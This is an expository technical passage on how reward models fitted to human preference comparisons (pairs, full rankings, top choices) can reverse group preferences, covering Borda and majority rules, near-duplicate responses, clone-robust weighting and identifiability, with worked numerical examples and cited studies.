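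### An example with 68 and 32 annotators

Suppose 68 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 32 rank them B, C, A. No single set of weights fits these rankings. Everyone prefers B to C and 68 prefer A to B, so under Bradley-Terry almost everyone should prefer A to C, but only 68 do.

Splitting the rankings into pairs gives A 68 wins over B and 68 over C, for a total of 136. B has 32 wins over A and 100 over C, for a total of 132. C has only its 32 wins over A. The all-pairs fit therefore puts A just ahead of B. The full-ranking fit reverses them:

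| | Observed | All-pairs fit | Full-ranking fit | Top-choice fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of A, B, C | none fit | 5.42, 5.09, 1 | 3.72, 3.97, 1 | 68, 32, 0 |
| A preferred to B | 68% | 52% | 48% | 68% |
| A preferred to C | 68% | 84% | 79% | 100% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 84% | 80% | 100% |
| A chosen from all three | 68% | 47% | 43% | 68% |
| B chosen from all three | 32% | 44% | 46% | 32% |

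Each fit satisfies its matching conditions. For A, the all-pairs fit predicts 51.6 wins over B and 84.4 over C, which add up to the observed 136. In the full-ranking fit, A is available at the first stage of all 100 rankings and at the second stage of the 32 that rank B first. The predicted number of picks is 100 × 0.428 + 32 × 0.788, or 68, which is how often annotators picked A.

The two fits differ because they count first places differently. Each time A comes first, the all-pairs fit counts two wins, one over B and one over C, while the full-ranking fit counts a single choice from three responses. The full-ranking fit therefore gives more weight to the second stage, the choice between the remaining two responses. This lowers A's reward relative to B's, because in that stage A loses all 32 of its comparisons with C and B wins all 68 of its own.

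The top-choice fit puts A first, with odds of 68 to 32. Nobody chose C, so its reward heads toward minus infinity and no finite value minimizes the loss, as with pairs from a perfect judge. The top choices don't record that 32 annotators prefer C to A.

This reversal between the all-pairs and full-ranking fits depends on how annotators are split. If a share s of them rank the responses A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A averages 2s wins per ranking and B averages 2 − s, so A leads in the all-pairs fit when s is above 2/3. In the full-ranking fit, A leads only when s is above about 0.692, the root of s³ + 3s² − 4s + 1 = 0 at which A and B tie. The two fits therefore disagree only when s is between about 66.7% and 69.2%. Among 100 annotators, that means 67, 68 or 69 must choose the first ranking. If the true share were 68%, a developer would need about 6,000 rankings of these responses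 for the sampled share to fall in that range 95% of the time.

The top-choice fit differs from the other two over a much wider range of s. It puts A first whenever s is above 50%, but the other two both put B first when s is between 50% and 66.7%, even though most annotators consider A the best of the three.

### How the mix of comparisons changes the order

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated annotators and a prompt asking for a favorite color. Of the annotators, 60% ranked the colors blue, red, green, and 40% ranked them red, green, blue. This is the pattern from the previous example, with blue as A, red as B and green as C.

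Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers drew a random pair of colors and a random annotator, and recorded which color that annotator preferred. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. When the data included only red and blue, the trained model almost always answered blue. When the data also included green, it almost always answered red, although every annotator's preference between red and blue was unchanged.

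The win rates explain the switch. Blue wins 60% of its comparisons with red and 60% of those with green. Red wins only 40% against blue but 100% against green, for an average of 70%. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry weights would be about 4.69 for red, 3.46 for blue and 1 for green. The fitted model would predict that 58% of annotators prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

The ranking also depends on how often green appears. If both colors in a pair come from the same pool and red and blue are equally common in it, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Adding near-duplicates of a response changes the mix in a similar way.

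A trained network matched the theory in the simulation, but the conditions were favorable. Each pair of colors appeared about 680 times, whereas a pair of real responses often appears only once. The simulation also doesn't measure how often real annotators divide in this way.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the order is far more sensitive. They prove a matching Borda result for Direct Preference Optimization. In their example, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Annotators prefer the second response to the first 50.2% of the time, but they prefer the first to the third 57.5% of the time and the second to the third only 52.0% of the time. If the first two responses are equally common, raising the third's share of the pool from 2% to 4% puts the first ahead of the second. These results are for unlimited data,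 so collecting more wouldn't help.

They also applied the calculation to a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for three political groups and found that moderately changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed which answer had the highest win rate.

The effect can be starker when preferences form a cycle. Suppose annotators are split equally among three rankings of responses A, B and C, namely A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the all-pairs fit gives every response the same reward. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fit gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1. Leaving out a different pair puts a different response first.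 *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the fitted rewards depend on which comparisons are in the dataset.

### Two conditions called IIA

Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the switch from blue to red as a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They mean the condition from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, not the multinomial logit property of the same name.

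The multinomial logit assumes IIA, which means that the other responses in the list don't change people's odds of choosing one response over another. Data can show that this assumption is false.

In social choice theory, IIA requires that a group's order of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The Borda count fails this requirement. Suppose the two-fifths of annotators who rank the colors red, green, blue move green to last place. Nobody has changed their order of red and blue, but with five annotators, red's score stays at 7 while blue's rises from 6 to 8, so blue overtakes red and wins.

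The color example shows how much the two conditions can differ. When annotators choose between red and blue, 60% choose blue and 40% choose red. Adding green leaves those shares unchanged, so the odds of choosing blue over red stay the same, but the learned order of the two colors reverses. The multinomial logit does fail for these annotators, but on blue and green. The odds of choosing blue over green are 60 to 40 when annotators see only those two, and 60 to 0 when red is also available.

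Failing the social-choice condition is also a weaker criticism than it sounds, because replacing the Borda count with another ranking rule can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, a rule that turns every possible set of voters' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy the condition and respect unanimous preferences only if it copies one voter.

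### Average win rate or majority winner?

When annotators disagree, a developer has to decide what the reward should represent. The best argument for average win rate is that it favors responses that most people find acceptable. In the 68/32 example, every annotator ranks B first or second, while 32 of them rank A last. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each reward is free to vary, the Borda count never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less.

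Ranking responses by average win rate can also give the same order as ranking them by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens if annotators' rewards for each response vary around its average by independent noise with the same distribution. The noise doesn't have to be Gumbel, so a Bradley-Terry fit can get the order right even when its formula for the probabilities is wrong, provided that disagreement is similar for every response.

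The reward model can rank responses wrongly when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, but the low-income minority finds this information very valuable. Including it gives a higher average reward but a lower win rate, so the reward model gives higher scores to responses that leave it out.

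A response's Borda count is its percentile in each annotator's own ordering of the responses, averaged over annotators. An annotator's top response gets the same percentile whether they love it or barely prefer it to the rest. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which can help if those preferences are dangerous. No method can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons alone, so a developer who wants to use average reward needs more information about the annotators.

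A related complaint is that average win rate favors bland responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one annotator type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest win rate but the lowest average reward. They also beat both long and short summaries in a majority vote, so switching to majority rule wouldn't help.

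Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for majority rule: if most annotators prefer blue to every other color, the language model should answer blue. A response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet winner in the 68/32 example. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) found in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that random utility models fitted to pairs don't always follow the majority, so the problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry.

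The Borda count can also reward dishonest annotators. In the color example, the annotators who favor blue could falsely rank green above red. With five annotators, blue would then win with a score of 6, against 5 for green and 4 for red.

But a majority winner may not exist, as the cycle shows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every ranking is equally likely, the probability that three annotators produce a majority winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. It proves similar results for some cases where rankings aren't equally likely. Real annotators often agree on which answers are good, so these results probably exaggerate how rare majority winners are in practice.

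Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, raise the more basic objection that an election has to produce a winner, whereas a reward model has to score many responses, including ones no annotator has seen. A rule about who should win therefore has no obvious equivalent for reward models. The comparison with an election seems closer for best-of-N, where the developer keeps only the top response.

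Developers who do want to follow the majority can change the labels instead of the model, by asking several annotators about each pair and recording only the majority's verdict. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Bradley-Terry fit to these labels orders responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the 68/32 example, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, as it would with any majority. Developers can also change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments.

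Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary reward models already match majority preferences in practice, because most datasets have only one label per pair. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons then gets the highest reward, but each "majority" is a single annotator, who may hold a minority view. If the reward model learns to give similar responses similar rewards, it averages over many such annotators, and its rewards move back toward average win rates in the population.

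## Why near-duplicate responses can reverse the learned preference

Near-duplicates are responses so alike that annotators are indifferent between them. They arise in preference data because a language model that answers the same prompt several times often gives the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of near-duplicates depends on how developers sample and filter responses as much as on what people prefer, so ideally it would not affect the rewards. In a top-choice fit, however, it can make a response that 40% of annotators prefer score higher than one that the other 60% prefer. Fits to pairs avoid this reversal, but near-duplicates can still change the order of the rewards when annotators disagree in more complicated ways.

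### Dogs, cats and felines

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a language model that has to guess a person's favorite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If they choose between the answers "dog" and "cat", each answer gets half of the choices, so the multinomial logit gives the two equal weights. A third answer, "feline", means the same as "cat" and gets the same weight. With all three answers available, the formula predicts that "dog" will get only a third of the choices, even though half of people still prefer dogs.

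Real dog lovers would still choose "dog", while cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", so the shares would be 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 for each of the others. The odds of choosing "dog" over "cat" would double, from 1 to 2, which violates IIA. Economists have an older version of this example about red and blue buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Debreu in 1960. Half of travelers prefer red buses to blue ones, and two companies make equally popular red buses. IIA then implies that two-thirds of travelers choose a red bus, only because there are two kinds.

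Near-duplicate responses can reverse the learned preference because their noise is correlated, as with the earlier annotator who prefers short answers. The multinomial logit assumes independent noise, so it gives a second copy of an answer its own chance to be ranked first. But someone who prefers dogs doesn't become more likely to choose cats because the options include both "cat" and "feline".

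The multinomial logit implies that two copies of an answer should together win more often than one. If they don't, the fitted model can match the data only by giving each copy a lower weight than a single copy would get.

### Two near-duplicates against one response

Xu and colleagues explain the reversal with an example in which 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. The annotators see two near-duplicates of the first kind, A and A′, and one response of the second kind, B.

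The annotators who prefer the first kind split evenly between A and A′, so the top-choice shares are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for A′ and 0.4 for B. A top-choice fit reproduces these shares, so the ratio of A's weight to B's is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and B gets the higher reward.

Suppose the same annotators rank all three responses and order A and A′ at random. Out of 100 rankings, 30 are A > A′ > B, 30 are A′ > A > B, 20 are B > A > A′, and 20 are B > A′ > A.

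An all-pairs fit to these rankings gives the right answer. Of the 100 rankings, 60 place A above B, 60 place A′ above B, and 50 place A above A′. Weights of 1.5 for A, 1.5 for A′ and 1 for B match all three figures exactly, since 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and 1.5/3 = 0.5. A's weight is 1.5 times B's, the same as if annotators had compared only A and B.

For the full-ranking fit, let x be the weight of A divided by the weight of B. A′ has the same weight as A by symmetry. At the first stage, B is available in all 100 rankings, and the model predicts that annotators pick it with probability 1/(2x + 1). In the 60 rankings that begin with A or A′, B is still available at the second stage, where its only rival is the other near-duplicate. There its predicted probability is 1/(x + 1). Annotators actually picked B 40 times, always at the first stage. As explained earlier, the fit makes the predicted number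 of picks equal the actual number:

100/(2x + 1) + 60/(x + 1) = 40

The solution is x = 2, which makes each term on the left equal to 20. This is higher than 1.5 because of the second stage, where the only annotators still choosing between B and a near-duplicate are those who prefer A and A′ to B, and they reject B every time. The first stage alone would give a ratio of 0.75, and including the second stage raises it to 2.

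| | Top-choice fit | All-pairs fit | Full-ranking fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A divided by weight of B | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Predicted share who prefer A to B (actual share 60%) | 43% | 60% | 67% |
| Support A needs to score higher than B, with two near-duplicates | 66.7% | 50% | 44.4% |
| Support A needs to score higher than B, with three near-duplicates | 75% | 50% | 40.9% |

The last two rows come from repeating the calculation at other levels of support to find where A and B tie. In the top-choice fit, k near-duplicates split their supporters, so each comes out ahead of B only if more than k/(k + 1) of annotators prefer the near-duplicates to B. The full-ranking fit has a smaller error in the opposite direction. With two near-duplicates, it puts A first when only 45% of annotators prefer A to B. Only the all-pairs fit follows the majority at every level of support.

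All three fits use the same annotators and the same list of three responses, but only the top-choice fit reverses the majority's preference. The reversal therefore comes from using only the top choice. In this example, long lists don't cause it if annotators rank every response and the developer splits the rankings into all pairs.

Splitting a top choice into pairs does not prevent this reversal. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a long list into several pairs might give more robust results, though they warn that this may have other flaws. If a developer pairs each winner with the two responses it beat, A beats B in 30 of the 100 lists and loses to B in 40, so the odds of A over B are still 0.75. The 30 annotators who picked A′ also prefer A to B, but only a full ranking records this.

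### How lopsided the lists have to be

In the example, every list has two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. Developers usually sample the responses from a language model instead, so the mix varies from list to list. Xu and colleagues' Proposition 4 covers this case. It assumes that:

- each list has K responses, and each response is independently of the majority's kind with probability z;
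- each annotator likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of the same kind;
- the reward model gives all responses of one kind the same reward.

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the majority's kind. Proposition 4 says that if K is at least 3 and

p < F(z) = (z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K)

then, as the data grow, a top-choice fit gives the minority's kind the higher reward, and a language model trained on that reward almost always produces the minority's kind.

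F(z) is the average share of responses of the majority's kind in lists that contain both kinds. Across all lists, the average share is z. Lists with only the majority's kind contribute z^K to that average, and lists with only the minority's kind contribute nothing, so the mixed lists contribute z − z^K. Dividing this by the probability that a list is mixed gives F(z).

This share is the threshold because the multinomial logit gives every response in a list the same chance of winning when the two kinds have equal rewards. The majority's kind would then win in proportion to its share of the list. It actually wins with probability p in every mixed list, however many copies there are. If p is below the average share, the majority's kind wins less often than it would if the rewards were equal, so the fit gives it the lower reward. Lists with only one kind of response do not affect the difference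 between the two rewards.

If 80% of sampled responses are of the majority's kind, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Responses in the list | Support the majority's kind needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 9 | 77% |

The threshold approaches 80% as lists grow longer. With lists of two it is always 50%, because every mixed list has one response of each kind. It is also 50% for lists of any length if the language model produces both kinds equally often. A reversal therefore requires lists of three or more and a language model that already produces the majority's preferred kind more often. The more often it produces that kind, the more support that kind needs to avoid a reversal. A developer who collects data in rounds could run into this problem, because each successful round of training would make the majority's preferred kind more common in the next round's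 lists.

Xu and colleagues also simulated this process, with 60% of annotators preferring one kind of response and 80% of sampled responses being of that kind. The trained language model consistently produced the majority's preferred kind when lists had two responses and there was enough data, but it consistently produced the other kind when lists were longer. For lists of three, 60% support is the threshold at which the two kinds would get equal rewards with unlimited data, so the proposition predicts a reversal only for lists of four or more.

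The claim that the language model "almost always" produces the minority's kind depends on the training setup, which balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model and puts more emphasis on reward as the dataset grows. With enough data, even a tiny difference in reward determines which kind the model produces. Training with less emphasis on reward would have a smaller effect. For example, if the probability of each response changed only in proportion to its weight, a weight ratio of 0.75 would lower the odds of producing the majority's kind from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1. The reward model would still rank the two kinds in the wrong order, but most responses would be of the kind that most people prefer.

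Developers are most likely to have only top choices when the data come from ordinary use of a product. Xu and colleagues give the example of a language model that suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one of them or writes a new one. The choice is free training data, but the agent has no reason to rank the rejected replies. Xu and colleagues also prove that Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model, fails under the same condition, because its loss for lists is the same multinomial logit loss written in terms of the language model's probabilities.

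### When the number of possible wordings matters

Some training methods are sensitive to near-duplicates even when annotators see only pairs. Xu and colleagues examine one such method, inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the variety of people's preferences. The language model also serves as the reward model, and a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces it.

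Suppose there are 10 equally likely ways to word the idea that 60% of annotators prefer, and n equally likely ways to word the idea that the other 40% prefer. With plenty of pairs, the fit makes each wording of the majority's idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the minority's idea. The total probability of producing the majority's idea is therefore

10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + n) = 15/(15 + n)

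This is 60% when n is 10, as intended, but only 13% when n is 100. Xu and colleagues expect the effect to favor long responses, because an idea that takes a thousand words has many more possible wordings than one that takes ten. They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration.

A separate reward model fitted to pairs doesn't have this problem. Its rewards don't have to sum to a fixed total across all possible responses, so wordings that never appear in the data can't lower the rewards of those that do.

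### An experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a real language model, trained as a reward model, would show the reversal. They used a single prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer, while GPT-4 added background, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. They sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

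The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. For 30% of the choices, they told it that it wanted a concise answer, and for the other 70%, that it was trying to learn more about the question. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time whether the list had one such answer or three, as should happen with near-duplicates. Under IIA, the share would have risen to 7/8 with three GPT-4 answers.

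The researchers then trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, on two sets of 800 lists. Each list had one answer from GPT-3.5, plus one answer from GPT-4 in the first set and three in the second. They used a top-choice fit for both sets and tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

The reward model trained on lists of two predicted the annotator's choice about 70% of the time. A reward model that always favored GPT-4's answer would do about as well, because annotators chose that answer about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on lists of four was right less than half the time and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher score.

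The theory predicts this result. In lists of four, the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The ratio of a GPT-4 answer's weight to the GPT-3.5 answer's weight is therefore 0.78, so the GPT-3.5 answer should score higher. If people ranked all four answers instead, an all-pairs fit would give a ratio of 2.33 and a full-ranking fit about 3.9, both in favor of GPT-4.

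Xu and colleagues make an error in explaining the result. They consider an annotator who chooses the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and state that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 with three informative answers. It would actually fall to 2/11, because the concise answer would have weight 2 and each informative answer weight 3. A probability of 2/3 is what a model fitted to the top choices from the lists of four would predict for a single pair. The error doesn't affect the experiment or the proofs.

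The experiment is stronger evidence that the reversal can happen in a trained network than that it happens often. With three near-duplicates, the theory predicts a reversal only when the majority has less than 75% support, and the researchers set support at about 70%. They also didn't test lists with two answers from each source. In those lists, each GPT-4 answer would get 35% of the choices and each GPT-3.5 answer 15%, so the top-choice fit should get the order right. That test would have separated the effect of longer lists from the effect of having more answers from one source.

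The results are averages over three training runs on one prompt, although Xu and colleagues report similar results on other prompts. Human annotators are also unlikely to be completely indifferent between three answers by the same language model. If they prefer some wordings to others, the noise terms are less alike and the distortion is smaller. There doesn't appear to be a published replication, so the size of the effect with human annotators is unknown.

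### Near-duplicates can also mislead a fit to pairs

With only two kinds of response, pairs always give the right order. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer the first kind, everyone is indifferent within each kind, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. Let the data contain k responses of the first kind and l of the second. If we count each response as winning half of its comparisons with itself and with its near-duplicates, the average win rates are

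first kind: (k/2 + l·p)/(k + l)

second kind: (l/2 + k·(1 − p))/(k + l)

The difference between the two win rates is p − 1/2 for any k and l. Adding copies changes both win rates by the same amount, so the order always follows the majority.

With three kinds of response, this protection can disappear. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, construct an example with responses X, Y and Z and three annotator types, each of which follows Bradley-Terry with its own weights:

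| Annotator type | Share of annotators | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

As a group, the annotators prefer X to Y 64% of the time, Y to Z 64% of the time and Z to X 55% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no single set of weights fits all three percentages. The fitted rewards follow average win rates, so X ranks first with 53%, followed by Y with 50% and Z with 47%.

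Adding an exact copy of Z to the data gives X and Y one more opponent, which Y usually beats and X usually loses to. X's average win rate falls to 51% and Y's rises to 53%, so Y overtakes X. No annotator has changed their mind about X or Y, and the copy contains no new information about what people want.

The same mechanism moved red ahead of blue when green was added in the earlier color example. Green was a new response that annotators had opinions about, so it arguably ought to have some influence. A change caused by a paraphrase is harder to defend. If a single set of Bradley-Terry weights fit every pair, adding copies would change nothing, because the same weights would still match all the comparisons. The problem therefore arises only when annotators disagree in a way that Bradley-Terry can't represent.

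A voting rule is independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change whether any other candidate wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition in 1987, and Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to rewards. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two almost the same reward and barely changes the other rewards. Their definition assumes that the observed win rates equal the true ones, so a failure can't be due to a shortage of data. They prove that the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit is not robust in this sense.

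### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

A developer can handle exact copies by merging their data before fitting the reward model. Near-duplicates are harder because no clear line separates a paraphrase from a different answer. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted likelihood that avoids drawing such a line but requires a way to measure how close two responses are. One option is to represent each response as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists.

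They give each response x a uniqueness weight v(x), which is separate from the weight w(x) in the choice formulas. Imagine picking a point at random from the space of all possible responses and finding the nearest response in the dataset. The uniqueness weight of x is the probability that x is the nearest. The weighted fit then minimizes

−Σ v(x)·v(y)·P(x beats y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2)·Σ v(x)·r(x)²

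The first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss over every ordered pair of responses, except that each pair counts in proportion to the uniqueness weights of both responses. The second sum is a small penalty on large rewards, which ensures that a solution exists.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the uniqueness weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-duplicate of the third response is added at (0.9, 1), most of the area that was closest to the third response is now closest to the near-duplicate. The near-duplicate gets a weight of 0.395 and the third response's weight falls to 0.025, for a total of 0.42. The weights of the first two responses fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

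The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent's contribution scaled by its uniqueness weight. Suppose X, Y and Z in the previous example each have a uniqueness weight of 1/3. If we add a copy of Z, Z and its copy get 1/6 each. Together they count as much as Z did alone, so X keeps its average win rate of 53% and stays in first place.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change gradually across the response space. When the responses in the data are evenly spread, the uniqueness weights are equal, so the weighted fit gives the same rewards as the ordinary fit.

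Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance and space. Developers no longer have to find duplicates, but they have to decide which responses count as close. An embedding that groups texts by topic could treat a correct answer and an incorrect one as near-duplicates. The method also gives a large uniqueness weight to any response far from all the others, which is desirable if the response expresses a neglected point of view but less so if it is garbled.

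### A test with descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated three types of annotator. Of these annotators, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. These preferences form the same kind of cycle as the X, Y and Z example, with romance as X, art as Y and food as Z.

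They created two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, each description was equally likely to focus on food, art or romance. In the second, they added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. They then fitted small neural networks to embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second, as the theory predicts. With the weighted fit, the average rewards were roughly the same on both datasets. The researchers had to choose a space of possible responses to estimate the uniqueness weights, and they used a high-dimensional cube, many of whose points may not correspond to any sensible answer. When they repeated the analysis with a space closer to the observed descriptions, romance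 still came first on both datasets.

The test is more realistic than the proof in that each description appeared in only one comparison, as is common in reward modeling, whereas the proof assumes many comparisons for every pair. But the researchers chose preferences that would produce a reversal, and the prompts forced the descriptions into separate categories. Procaccia and colleagues caution that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably be more balanced, and that their test doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

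### Choosing probabilities instead of scores

Developers can also avoid the effect of exact copies by not reducing preferences to a single score. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that, on average, annotators prefer a response drawn from the lottery at least half the time over one drawn from any other set of probabilities. For X, Y and Z, the probabilities are about 42%, 15% and 42%. If an exact copy of Z is added to the data, the two copies share Z's 42%, and the probabilities of X and Y stay the same. In the color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, this method almost always answered blue, with or without green in the data.

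However, Halpern and colleagues note that merely similar responses can still change a maximal lottery, no matter how close they are. A lottery also doesn't score responses individually, so a developer couldn't use it in place of a reward model to pick the best of N new responses.

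## What pairs and longer rankings can and cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. When the logit assumptions hold, pairwise comparisons identify the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not the zero point of the rewards, and they can't separate the size of a preference from the amount of noise in it. Without the logit assumptions, they also don't determine how people would choose from longer lists, or whether annotators disagree because they are unsure or because they want different things. In each case, different populations of annotators would produce exactly the same data, so we can't distinguish them by improving the fit or collecting more comparisons.

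### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The same is true of the multinomial logit probabilities at each stage of a ranking, so longer rankings do not help identify the constant. Statisticians usually fix it by convention. For example, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) require the weights in a list to add up to 1 in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*.

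If no chain of comparisons links two groups of responses, the data can't determine how the rewards in one group compare with those in the other. Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Raising the rewards of C and D by 10 doesn't change the predicted probabilities for the compared pairs, so the data can't show whether B is better than C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that if chains of comparisons link all the responses and some set of Bradley-Terry rewards matches every pair, those rewards are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them.

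Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. InstructGPT's training data, with 33,000 prompts, left about 33,000 of these constants undetermined. Adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores would fit the annotators' choices equally well. If a recipe and a mathematical proof answer different prompts, the difference between their scores therefore comes from the network's design and training rather than from those choices. The constant cancels in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer one prompt, and an outside option can determine it.

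### The scale of reward and the size of the noise

If the Gumbel noise in the random utility model is s times its standard size, the probability that A beats B becomes

σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / s )

Doubling both the rewards and the noise scale s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so data can fix only their ratio. The usual formulas set s to 1, so they measure reward in units of noise. A fitted difference of 0.69 might be a mild preference that annotators judge carefully or a strong one that they judge carelessly. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009), which treats rewards as weighted sums of features, instead fixes the scale by requiring the vector of feature weights to have length 1.

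The scale can affect the order of the responses when there are several annotator types, but not when there is only one. Shirali and colleagues show this with their earlier example, in which the order of two responses depended on how common a third one was. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the fit ranks the first response above the second. Doubling the noise without changing any reward reverses their order.

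The amount of noise may also differ between comparisons. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention annotators give the comparison, plus a default tendency such as a habit of picking the first answer. If attention is the same for every comparison and there is no default tendency, attention only rescales the rewards. If attention varies, a 50/50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that annotators didn't notice. Xing proves that, in general, the choices alone aren't enough to separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

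Uneven attention can also cause a Bradley-Terry fit to rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. B and C have the same layout, which makes C's faults easy to see beside B, so annotators choose B 75% of the time. A's different layout makes it hard to compare with either, so annotators choose it over each only 55% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but B's average win rate is 60% and A's is 55%, so the fit puts B first. Xing gives a similar example.

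Other measurements can help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time an annotator takes to answer, because people often answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations with artificial response times, it needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. That advantage depends on speed reflecting strength of preference within each group.

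### Pairs do not determine choices from longer lists

Under Bradley-Terry, pairwise comparisons determine each response's weight. Using those weights to calculate the probability of any choice from a longer list requires assuming the multinomial logit. Without that assumption, pairwise comparisons don't determine those probabilities, as two populations of annotators show. In the first, all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In the second, half the annotators rank them A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A.

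| | All six rankings equally common | Half A, B, C and half C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| B chosen from all three | 33% | 0% |
| All-pairs fit: weights of A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Full-ranking fit: weights of A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.41, 1 |
| Top-choice fit: weights of A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

No dataset of separate pairs can distinguish these populations, although B is the favorite of a third of people in the first and of nobody in the second. In the second population, the all-pairs fit ties B with A and C, the top-choice fit ranks it last, and the full-ranking fit ranks it first. The full-ranking fit favors B because every annotator who puts A or C first then chooses B over the remaining response.

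Pairwise preferences limit the share of people who can rank a response first. If 70% of people prefer B to A and 80% prefer B to C, at most 70% can rank B first, because anyone who does must prefer it to both A and C. At least 50% must rank B first, because the 30% who prefer A to B and the 20% who prefer C to B make up at most half of all people. The multinomial logit model gives a single value in that range, about 60%.

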